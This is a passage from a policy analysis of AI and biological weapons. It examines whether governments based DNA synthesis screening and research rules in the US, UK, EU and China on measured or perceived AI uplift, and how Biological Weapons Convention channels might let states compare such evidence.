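The mobile laboratories also show how easily people can mistake a design for a working capability. An American contractor drew the laboratories from Curveball's description, and an independent laboratory judged the designs workable. According to Leitenberg's *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, an aide to the deputy director of central intelligence wrote in December 2002 that contractors had confirmed or replicated the design, and added "it works". Aftergood (2006) reports in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that Leitenberg later concluded nobody had built even a mock-up, so apparently there were only drawings.

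Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological threat assessment at Arizona State University, has long argued that such assessments pay too much attention to technology and too little to the people and organisations that have to make it work. A design can be technically sound even if no available crew could run it. A similar gap appeared in the AI trials, where people with chatbots wrote much better plans but showed no clear gain on the core laboratory tasks.

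In an essay for Centrum Balticum, Vogel extends the argument to governments that use AI to look for weapons programmes. AI could search scientific papers, purchasing records and satellite images far faster than people. But it works only with information that someone can record as data, so it can't assess tacit knowledge, and it is poor at inferring intent. It can also invent facts, or draw false conclusions from data an adversary has planted. An automated system could therefore repeat the Curveball mistake by relying on many records that all trace back to one bad source.

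Analysts who paid more attention to skill would still make some errors. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists didn't understand molecular biology. An analyst judging by that would probably have dismissed the possibility of a large genetic engineering programme, but the state spent heavily for years and built one. Low skill is a much better reason to doubt the capability of a lone attacker than that of a government that can afford to train people.

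### The case against technology as the driver

Cross and Carus reject the idea that better technology will push states towards biological weapons. Their strongest evidence is that fewer states seem to have offensive programmes now than in the late 1970s, when about ten did, the most at any one time. In April 2025 the American government accused only Russia and North Korea of having one. It also finds activities in Iran and China suspicious, and counting those two would bring the total to four. Biology advanced enormously over those decades, so if technology were the main driver, the number should have risen.

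They think states lost interest mainly because biological weapons have little military use. Japan's attacks on China are the only known large-scale use. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Secret weapons also bring no prestige and can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about them. Britain, France and the United States gave up their biological weapons and relied on nuclear weapons.

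Cross and Carus give the international norm against biological weapons a smaller role, arguing that governments readily ban weapons they consider useless. Michelle Bentley, another contributor to the NTI collection, thinks policymakers have neglected the taboo and should build more policy around it. The Soviet case supports Cross and Carus, because signing the treaty didn't stop the Soviet programme, though it gave the state another reason to hide it.

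The evidence that biological weapons are of little use is weaker than Cross and Carus suggest. The fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 hardly shows that governments consider nuclear weapons useless. The count of current biological programmes also depends on intelligence agencies that, as Cross and Carus say, grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Even so, hidden programmes would have to outnumber suspected ones for today's total to match its past peak.

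Cross and Carus also find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past programmes. They point out that Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of secret biological weapons work without prompting other countries to start their own. This is a weak test because, by their own account, most of the world didn't believe Russia. The dilemma concerns what states do when they are afraid, and the Allied programmes of the Second World War are an example.

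Cross and Carus's case is more persuasive about governments than about individuals. A state that sees no use for a biological weapon won't build one just because a chatbot makes it easier, but an apocalyptic group might not care about military usefulness. In October 2025 they called AI's effect on less skilled attackers "untested and unproven". Active Site has since tested part of that effect, and its results for mid-2025 models give their scepticism some support.

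### How much a few secret programmes can show

About two dozen countries have had biological weapons programmes since 1900, though historians disagree about some of them. Zilinskas writes that Poland and Italy had no offensive programmes before the Second World War, while Cross and Carus discuss programmes in both. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two could change a general conclusion about why states want these weapons.

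The best-known cases aren't a representative sample, because historians tend to study false beliefs that preceded a weapons programme or a war. If a government wrongly suspected a rival and did nothing, there may be no record of it. The cases therefore show that false beliefs can contribute to dangerous decisions, but not how often they do.

Most programmes began for reasons that nobody outside the government knows, which weakens both sides of the debate. Cross and Carus are right that there is little evidence for the security dilemma, but there is also little evidence about what else led most governments to start these programmes.

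The Soviet evidence is especially hard to interpret. Official documents on the offensive programme remain secret, so historians rely on memoirs and interviews with scientists from its civilian branch, who lacked the clearance to know how leaders made decisions. The scientists can describe what the KGB told them about the United States, but not whether the Politburo believed it. They also have a reason to emphasise those briefings, since an American threat is a more sympathetic reason for building weapons than money or a career.

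Iraq is much better documented. The Silberman-Robb commission could compare all the intelligence reports behind the American judgements with what investigators found after the invasion. No historian has been able to do this for the Soviet decision, and FAS notes that an unknown number of American reports on the Soviet programme are also still classified.

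## What governments did, and what evidence they had at the time

Most trials, benchmark scores and policies have public dates, so it is possible to see which results existed when a government acted. This is a rougher version of the check that investigators could eventually make in Iraq, where they compared what American officials had believed about Iraq's weapons with what was there.

This section tests the claim that governments have based policy on perceived rather than measured uplift. For each policy, it covers what researchers had measured by that date, what evidence the policy document gives, whether the policy changed when results did, and what else could explain it. Other explanations matter most for synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA and RNA to order check what customers want and who they are. Governments now often justify screening by pointing to AI, but people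 were asking for it long before chatbots existed.

| Policy | What researchers had measured | Evidence in the document | Did it move with results? | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI, October 2023 | No controlled study | No test results; orders studies | No. A screening framework followed two null results | Officials were already revising screening guidance |
| Repeal of that order, January 2025 | Two null planning studies; rising benchmark scores | No uplift result | No | A new president |
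| US order on biological research, May 2025 | AI outscoring most virologists on a written test | Dangers of laboratory research | No. Screening rules stalled while scores rose | Dispute over the origin of COVID-19 |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Large gains in written plans | A general warning about AI | Partly. The warning followed the results, but a new rule took 16 months | Competition with China |
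| US Senate screening bill, January 2026 | Large gains in written protocols | Supporters describe a "real possibility" | No. Support grew after a null laboratory trial | Requests from industry |
| US research policy, July 2026 | Null laboratory trial; higher scores | Sets up a group to monitor AI | No. It exempts most computational work | Dispute over the origin of COVID-19 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | The same, plus the government's own tests | A general statement that AI could lower barriers | Possibly | Industrial policy; pandemic preparation |
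| US screening policy, November 2026 | The same | The "convergence of AI and biology" | Unclear | An overdue deadline; older proposals |

The second and third columns support the claim, since none of these policies seems to rely on a measured gain in anyone's ability to make a weapon. The fourth column is harder to reconcile with it, because American policy didn't follow perceived uplift very closely either.

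### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons" (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make such weapons and to recommend rules to the president. It also required the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for synthesis screening.

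That section cites no test results. Its closest thing to a finding is a remark that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA. Little evidence was available to cite in October 2023. Officials had seen Rocco Casagrande's test tubes, and senators had heard Dario Amodei's forecast, but RAND and OpenAI did not publish their comparisons of AI with the internet until January 2024.

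The order was therefore based on perceived uplift, but much of what it did about AI and biology was to seek evidence, which is a sensible response to a worrying but untested belief. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the two studies as attempts to understand how AI could both worsen and reduce biological risks. The screening part went further by requiring agencies to make compliance a condition of research funding, whatever the studies found.

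The two studies of January 2024 found no statistically significant gain from chatbots. Three months later, the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Under it, federal agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow its practices. Both studies were too small to rule out a useful gain, and screening also guards against people who have never used a chatbot, so the framework's publication is not strong evidence that officials ignored the science.

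Officials did change the framework in response to comments from scientists and companies. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the April draft covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin, while the September version covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The commenters knew what screening costs and how often it raises false alarms. This information was not about uplift, but it had more visible influence on the rule than any trial of AI.

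President Donald Trump repealed the 2023 order in January 2025. The doubts Peppin and colleagues had raised the month before could have been cited as a scientific reason, but the first *International AI Safety Report*, published that January, presented the risk as more serious. The simplest explanation for the repeal is that Trump was cancelling his predecessor's AI policy.

The order was repealed before much of the work it commissioned was ready. Epstein and colleagues note that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet produced its screening specifications, and Homeland Security had not produced its method for stress-testing suppliers. The National Academies published their review, which the order had also called for, in March 2025, two months after the repeal. The review gave a fairly restrained account of what design tools could do. If it had appeared a year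 earlier, the White House would have had an answer to its question while the framework was still a draft.

Later AI policy focused on other dangers. Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as continuing a shift away from the safety concerns of the 2023 order.

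### Fifteen months past the deadline

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. Its main target was dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. It also required OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The order called for stronger enforcement and for coverage of research without federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, such research makes up about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States.

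On paper, this tightened the rules, but it left the existing rule in doubt only nine days after its first stage was due to take effect. The 90 days ran out in August 2025, but the replacement did not come until November 2026.

Specialists disagreed about what applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the May order had overridden the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the old framework's second stage to begin on 13 October 2026 as planned, although the government had not issued the guidance that companies needed to follow it.

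Concern about AI grew fastest during the delay. In that time, AI companies added precautionary safeguards, Anthropic's statements about known weapons became stronger, and benchmark scores kept rising.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The plan also presented screening as a critical safeguard, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from AEI, a conservative research organisation. At the time, the status of the White House's main rule against misuse of synthetic DNA was unresolved.

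Neither the published trials nor perceived uplift alone explains American policy. Had the government followed the trials, it would have relaxed its policy in early 2024, tightened it from spring 2025 and perhaps relaxed it a little after Active Site's results in February 2026. Had it followed perceived uplift, it would have tightened its policy almost throughout. Instead, it published a framework after two null results, left the framework in doubt as scores rose, and replaced it nine months after another null result.

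Lack of capacity explains the delay better than any belief about AI does. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, point to staff and budget cuts that stalled biosecurity work at the health department, and a Congress that was passing fewer bills than ever. Officials could have been worried about the risk and still lacked the staff to write the rule.

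The policy on gain-of-function research finally appeared in July 2026. It stops federal funding for the dangerous experiments but does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" such as certain foreign countries is involved. The policy does apply if researchers plan to make a dangerous agent they designed on a computer. Nextgov also reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

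This exemption has a reasonable basis. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) cautions Congress that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may present no risk. But a federally funded group could publish a design or model that someone else, with no federal money, then uses in a laboratory the policy doesn't cover.

### The Senate bill and the November 2026 policy

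In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require every supplier that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to American customers to screen orders, regardless of who is paying. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests of the suppliers, according to AEI. The bill exempts materials that pose no credible threat to public health.

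Active Site published its laboratory trial the following month, and the result did not visibly slow the bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from one of the letter's organisers, lists Nobel laureates, national security specialists and DNA manufacturers among the other signatories. Later that month the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking whether the White House was considering tighter rules.

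The open letter's signatories wrote of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". That claim is about future models, so a null result from the models of mid-2025 does little to refute it. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reported the claim less carefully, saying that the chief executives had cited evidence that AI systems are eroding the barriers. A legislator who read only the article would think that someone had measured the erosion.

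The White House issued its new screening policy on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years.
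- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers declared their own compliance. The main change is that NIST will now test them. It will also write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern.

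The policy's main mismatch with concerns about AI is that it binds federally funded buyers, while most warnings about chatbots describe a novice working alone, who has no federal grant to lose. The policy reaches that person only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Nothing requires them to, though many may do so because running two systems is inconvenient and federally funded researchers buy a large share of the DNA sold in the United States. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

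The White House can attach conditions to research grants on its own authority, but a rule for the whole private market probably needs Congress. Officials designing a policy mainly for novices with chatbots would have wanted to bind suppliers, as the Senate bill does. Their choice of funding conditions doesn't prove that they had something else in mind, because it reflects the president's powers more than anyone's estimate of uplift.

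The policy also puts no duties on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the burden falls on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the companies that make the AI models or design tools. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving an agency broad authority over AI and biology.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, describes specialists' qualified support for the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also approved of the rules, but found some key terms vague and expected a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety staff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought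 screening was necessary but one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the Cotton–Klobuchar bill with a similar one in the House of Representatives, and to direct NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. The testing request concerns design tools, so it would make sense even if chatbots gave novices no help.

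### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted what appears to be the government's own description of the lab. The reasons it gives are general: AI is "changing the biological risk landscape", brings new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The description cites no measurements, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had measured more than almost any other public body.

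The lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will also help the medicines regulator deal with AI-designed drugs, but it won't try to measure uplift or restrict chatbots. The government wants it to be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, supported by the £100 million of public funds, the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some philanthropic money.

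Much of this would be worth doing to prepare for a natural pandemic, and some of the motive is industrial. According to the description, Britain aims to lead the world in AI-enabled biosecurity, and the lab's partners include Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology. Reid sees the lab as part of an effort to stay relevant in AI while lagging behind the United States and China. The same announcement included £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, £130 million for finding weaknesses in the country's cyber defences and £23 million for an institute on AI's economic effects. The range of this spending shows that the government is responding to AI in general, not only to biological uplift.

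Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. Mehta and Hopkins note that it has no enforcement mechanism comparable to American funding conditions. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed much stricter rules in its Biotech Act, which would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. The Act is likely to be adopted in 2027.

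Britain has only voluntary guidance. If measured uplift determined how strict a government's rules are, Britain's would be stricter than that, and probably the strictest of the three. Mehta and Hopkins's explanation is that the EU regulates technology heavily in general and Britain tends to follow the United States. New Zealand has also proposed mandatory screening, but the bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, not over legislators' beliefs about chatbots.

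In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make and use biological weapons. The wording is close to that of American warnings, so the perception of uplift isn't limited to the West. China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, too early to be a response to chatbots.

China has acknowledged the danger in an official document but has no national rule on synthesis screening, which others consider the obvious response. Mehta and Hopkins call it the largest market without one. Big Chinese suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and attest that they follow its screening standards. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the lack of a national rule to weaker diplomatic contact with the United States, which is plausible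 but hard to test.

Most suppliers elsewhere are also not required to screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. They think governments usually haven't required screening because they haven't considered it, not because anyone opposes it.

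### Proposals older than chatbots

The history by Epstein and colleagues shows that by 2006 specialists had already suggested most of the screening measures governments are now adopting, which is an argument against AI as the cause of those policies. In 2002, scientists in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them said they had meant it as a warning. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

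| Idea | Early proposal | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all DNA orders for dangerous sequences | George Church, Harvard geneticist, 2004 | Voluntary guidance, 2010 |
| Control the machines that make DNA | George Church, 2004 | 2024 framework; November 2026 policy |
| Make federal funding depend on using compliant suppliers | Government advisory board, 2006 | 2024 framework; November 2026 policy |
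| Set common mandatory standards for screening | Government advisory board, 2006 | NIST standards under the November 2026 policy |
| Require all commercial suppliers to screen | Policy options from three research institutes, 2007 | Cotton–Klobuchar bill, not yet law |

The revision of the 2010 guidance also began for reasons other than AI. In January 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. That year the White House began a review of the guidance. The review lapsed, and the health department restarted it in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023, the same month as Biden's order. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* cites a 2018 National Academies report that ranked the recreation of known pathogens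 among the most pressing biodefence risks. The centre mentions AI as an additional concern.

AI may still explain why governments acted when they did. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Most of the increase came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three of the 18 actions came earlier, although one of those was a letter from Representative Anna Eshoo about biological risks from AI. Seven of the 18 came before the first controlled studies of AI uplift in January 2024.

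The count is a rough guide and is better evidence of attention than of action, because it gives a letter from a member of Congress the same weight as an executive order. It also leaves out steps such as the health department's 2020 request for comments.

Nearly all the other pressures existed before 2023 but had not produced a binding federal requirement. Specialists had proposed one in 2006. A research institute reported in 2015 that a funding condition would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply. Industry had asked for sensible rules for more than 15 years, and the world had been through a pandemic. The first federal requirement then came out of an order about AI. This is decent evidence that perceived uplift got an old proposal adopted, though it didn't shape the proposal's content.

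### The pandemic, China and industry

COVID-19 best explains the May 2025 order and the research policy that followed. Some American politicians believe that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and both documents target the kind of experiments they blame. The dispute over that belief does not depend on anyone's view of chatbots. Nextgov reports that the research policy came out in July 2026, the day before the retired health official Anthony Fauci's testimony at a contentious Senate hearing.

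The pandemic explains screening less well. It made biosecurity more prominent, but the federal review began two years earlier, and screening wouldn't have stopped a natural outbreak or an accident with a virus that a laboratory already had.

Competition with China gives American officials reasons for both light and strict rules, which may be why American policy looks inconsistent. It is a reason for light rules on American AI companies, because officials don't want to give up a lead. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls American dominance essential and lists overreaching regulation as a security risk. Competition is also a reason for strict rules on foreign laboratories. The July 2026 policy closely matches this pattern, since it exempts computational research unless an entity of concern is involved. Mehta and Hopkins add that federal agents found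 an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas run by Chinese nationals, which led to calls for tighter biosecurity, especially towards suppliers from China.

Industry wanted common rules before either of these. Suppliers formed a consortium in 2006 partly because they feared badly drafted laws. In 2009 two large manufacturers announced a faster and cheaper way to screen that left out human experts. Critics called it less effective than what many companies already did, and the two withdrew it within months. The episode illustrates the competitive pressure on suppliers. Screening costs money, the price of DNA keeps falling, and careful companies lose business to careless ones unless a rule binds them all. The preamble of the November 2026 policy describes the same disadvantage for responsible firms.

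Large suppliers may also gain from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously and suggest independent screening services and clear public standards so that smaller companies don't have to build their own systems.

AI companies have a different interest in mandatory screening, because it puts a check between their models and a weapon, and DNA suppliers pay for it. A sceptic could reasonably see the June 2026 letter as AI companies asking the government to regulate somebody else. But in the same month Anthropic published a proposal that would also put duties on AI developers, including tests for catastrophic risks and accountability to a government agency. The DNA manufacturers who signed the letter presumably didn't think AI companies were taking advantage of them.

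These explanations are compatible, and different ones fit different policies. The content of the screening rules came from older proposals, perceived uplift probably created much of the urgency in 2023, and the repeal and the long delay had more to do with American politics and administration. The dispute over COVID-19 explains the research policies, and AI had little to do with them. There is little sign that measured uplift shaped policy anywhere, except possibly in Britain, where the government continued to fund an institute that repeatedly found reasons for concern.

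### What would be worth doing anyway

Some of these measures would make sense even if AI gave would-be attackers very little help, so they may be good policy even if governments adopted them for the wrong reasons.

Righetti's central estimates for GovAI can be used to assess the value of synthesis screening. They put expected deaths from deliberate epidemics at about 2,000 a year without the main AI scenario and 14,000 with it. Suppose that a screening rule would prevent 1% of those deaths and that a government values each life saved at $10 million (both figures are invented).

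| Yearly cost of the rule | Benefit without the AI scenario: $200 million | Benefit with the AI scenario: $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Worth it | Worth it |
| $500 million | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $2 billion | Not worth it | Not worth it |

A cheap rule is worth its cost whether or not AI has changed the risk, and a very expensive one is not worth it in either case, so evidence about uplift matters only for rules whose cost is in between. The rate of attempted attacks is so uncertain that a rule's benefits with and without uplift could both easily be ten times higher or lower. That would shift the range of costs where the evidence matters, but there would still be such a range.

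Britain's lab is easier to defend than screening, because earlier detection and faster vaccines also help against natural outbreaks, which are certain to happen. The case for limiting gain-of-function research depends on how likely laboratory accidents are and how much useful science the limits prevent, and very little on AI. Testing and disclosure rules for AI companies are also easy to defend, because they help to show whether uplift is small.

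Whether other measures are justified does depend on the size of the effect. Blocking a wide range of biological questions in chatbots, restricting open-weight models or limiting who may use design tools would all make work harder for many legitimate researchers. If chatbots add little to what people can find on the internet, these restrictions would improve safety by almost nothing.

Uplift also affects which screening rule a country needs. In Righetti's model, most of the risk comes from biologists with doctorates when the AI scenario is excluded, and from science graduates when it is included. Many of the biologists work at institutions with federal grants, where the November 2026 policy applies to what they order through the laboratory. The policy does not apply to a graduate who orders DNA with their own money. Greater uplift therefore strengthens the case for binding every supplier,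 as the Senate bill would.

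## Diplomatic channels for comparing evidence between states

A government can't tell from national rules what AI can do in a rival country. Suppose Chinese officials tell their American counterparts that China's newest model gives novices almost no help with biology. The Americans might suspect that China tested an older model or is hiding a worse result. The model's answers and the test participants' laboratory notes could show whether the claim is true, but if it is false, those records might help someone make a weapon. They would also reveal how advanced Chinese AI is, which China may want to keep secret.

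A useful channel for this kind of evidence must give the other side reason to believe the results, avoid spreading dangerous findings or secrets, and deliver the results while people still use the models tested. These goals often conflict. Raw data are more convincing than a summary but more dangerous to share. A result is easier to believe if foreign observers watched the test, but governments may need months or years to agree on who can watch.

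### What the treaty provides

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has nearly 190 members and no verification system. Members that suspect another of violating it have four main tools, all created decades before AI chatbots.

| Tool | What it involves | Credibility | Hazard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Members meet to discuss a suspicion | Low, because the accused state chooses what to disclose | Low | Months |
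| Confidence-building measures | Members declare laboratories, biodefence work and outbreaks | Low, because nobody checks the declarations | Low | Once a year |
| Complaint to the UN Security Council | The council can start an investigation | High if inspectors get access | Moderate | Slow, and five countries can veto it |
| UN Secretary-General's investigation | Experts examine an alleged attack | Fairly high | Moderate | Only after an alleged attack |

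Russia tried two of these tools in 2022. It called a consultative meeting about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, which ended without agreement. It then asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. There is little sign that either step changed any government's mind.

The yearly declarations have a poor record on credibility. The Soviet Union began filing them in 1987, while it was running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history, and many members file nothing. The forms have no section on AI, but one would be easy to add. A government could list the models it had tested for biological ability, the kind of test and the overall result. This would reveal almost nothing dangerous, but the information would be up to a year old and nobody would check it.

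Changing the forms also requires consensus, and members want different changes. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva by an independent observer, describes Russia pressing for consideration of its proposal on military laboratories abroad.

### Visits and the protocol that failed

Governments have tried to make declarations more believable by visiting each other's sites. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation that included Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, toured American facilities, including former weapons sites. Alibek later said that the tour convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme, but that his superiors wanted a report claiming they did. If his account is right, the visit convinced an expert but didn't change the official Soviet position.

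In September 1992, after Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to a series of mutual visits. Teams went to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments couldn't agree on how to visit military ones, and the process lapsed. The visits therefore never reached Russia's military laboratories, which the Western governments suspected most. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

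BWC members spent the same decade negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and investigations to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Talks on verification have largely stagnated since then, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Some specialists now doubt that true verification is possible.

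AI models are easier to check than laboratories in one respect, because two governments that distrust each other can run the same test on identical copies of a model. But this works only if both have a copy, and governments are most likely to worry about the models a rival doesn't share.

### The working group's last week

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate covers "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). The members hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that target and arranged three more one-week sessions for 2026.

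At the second of these, in August, the chair announced that delegations had agreed 90.6% of the text of the final report. The agreement is provisional, and no state has to keep to any part of it if the whole report fails. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest subjects, including sanctions, the powers of the members' annual meeting and when decisions need consensus. On the first day of the session, delegations reopened wording they had already accepted in informal talks. The chair told them that they were paid to find language everybody could accept.

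Any member can block the report. According to CBW Events, two delegations, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. The United States also had reservations in August, including questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

The August session ended with a short procedural report but no agreement on the group's draft report. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the treaty's secretariat circulated a seventh revision of the draft a few days later. The group's tenth and last planned session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. At their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December, members are due to choose dates for the 2027 review conference, which is supposed to act on the group's report.

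The most important part of the draft for AI is a proposed scientific advisory body. Its experts would act as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They could give every member the same account of published uplift research, which would be most useful to countries without their own AI institute.

In August, delegations still hadn't decided whether the body would report every year or only to the review conferences, which meet every five years. A five-yearly report would be almost useless for AI, because one written in December 2021 would have predated ChatGPT and still been the latest edition in the autumn of 2026. The chair also wants the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise they might have to wait for the next one in 2032.

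Even an annual report would have to rely on what governments and companies chose to share. Money is another obstacle, because the first phase of strengthening the treaty would cost two to three times the current budget, according to estimates reported by CBW Events.

### An AI system that "everyone can trust"

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification proposals for more than two decades, and the announcement surprised many specialists. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

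The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on a disarmament blog whose writer has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes what followed. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could

- improve the yearly declarations
- help members collect the information for them and fill in the forms
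- flag research that might be a problem
- help countries monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks and trace their origin
- improve the screening of DNA orders.

Most of these would help governments supervise biology at home or report on it. DiNanno said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he didn't explain how, and he didn't connect verification to AI when he returned to it in his last paragraph. Officials at the event avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence in it. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiations. Despite its praise, Russia blocked the agenda for that month's meeting of BWC members, which ended after one day instead of three.

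Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, had argued earlier in December that specialists were focusing too much on the proposal's technical content. He wrote that AI won't solve verification, but that a president who had shown little interest in multilateral treaties was offering to help one. Diplomats could make practical use of the offer, he suggested, by letting the United States supply poorer countries with AI for medical research and for their declarations. This would give Trump a new market for American technology and bring the BWC attention and money.

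The Trench argues that the offer had no substance. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the presentations in Geneva were mostly introductions to what AI can do.

Events since then support The Trench's view. Fluegel had warned that the opportunity would pass if nobody acted on it, and by August 2026 American negotiators were questioning the wording on verification rather than promoting a system of their own. His more modest suggestion still makes sense, because a tool that helps small health ministries complete a long form would be useful whatever Trump meant.

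States would also have trouble trusting the verification system itself. Suppose an American model searched scientific papers and purchasing records and flagged a Chinese laboratory as suspicious. China could reasonably ask who trained the model, what data it used and whether it would flag an American laboratory just as readily. If each country used its own model, the two might disagree. The governments would first have to test the system together on cases with known answers, and there are few of those. DiNanno acknowledged that AI brings political and technical difficulties but didn't explain how to solve them.

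### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed that year. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to try again. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who see the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

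In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to China that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. The quoted passages don't mention biology, and they are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

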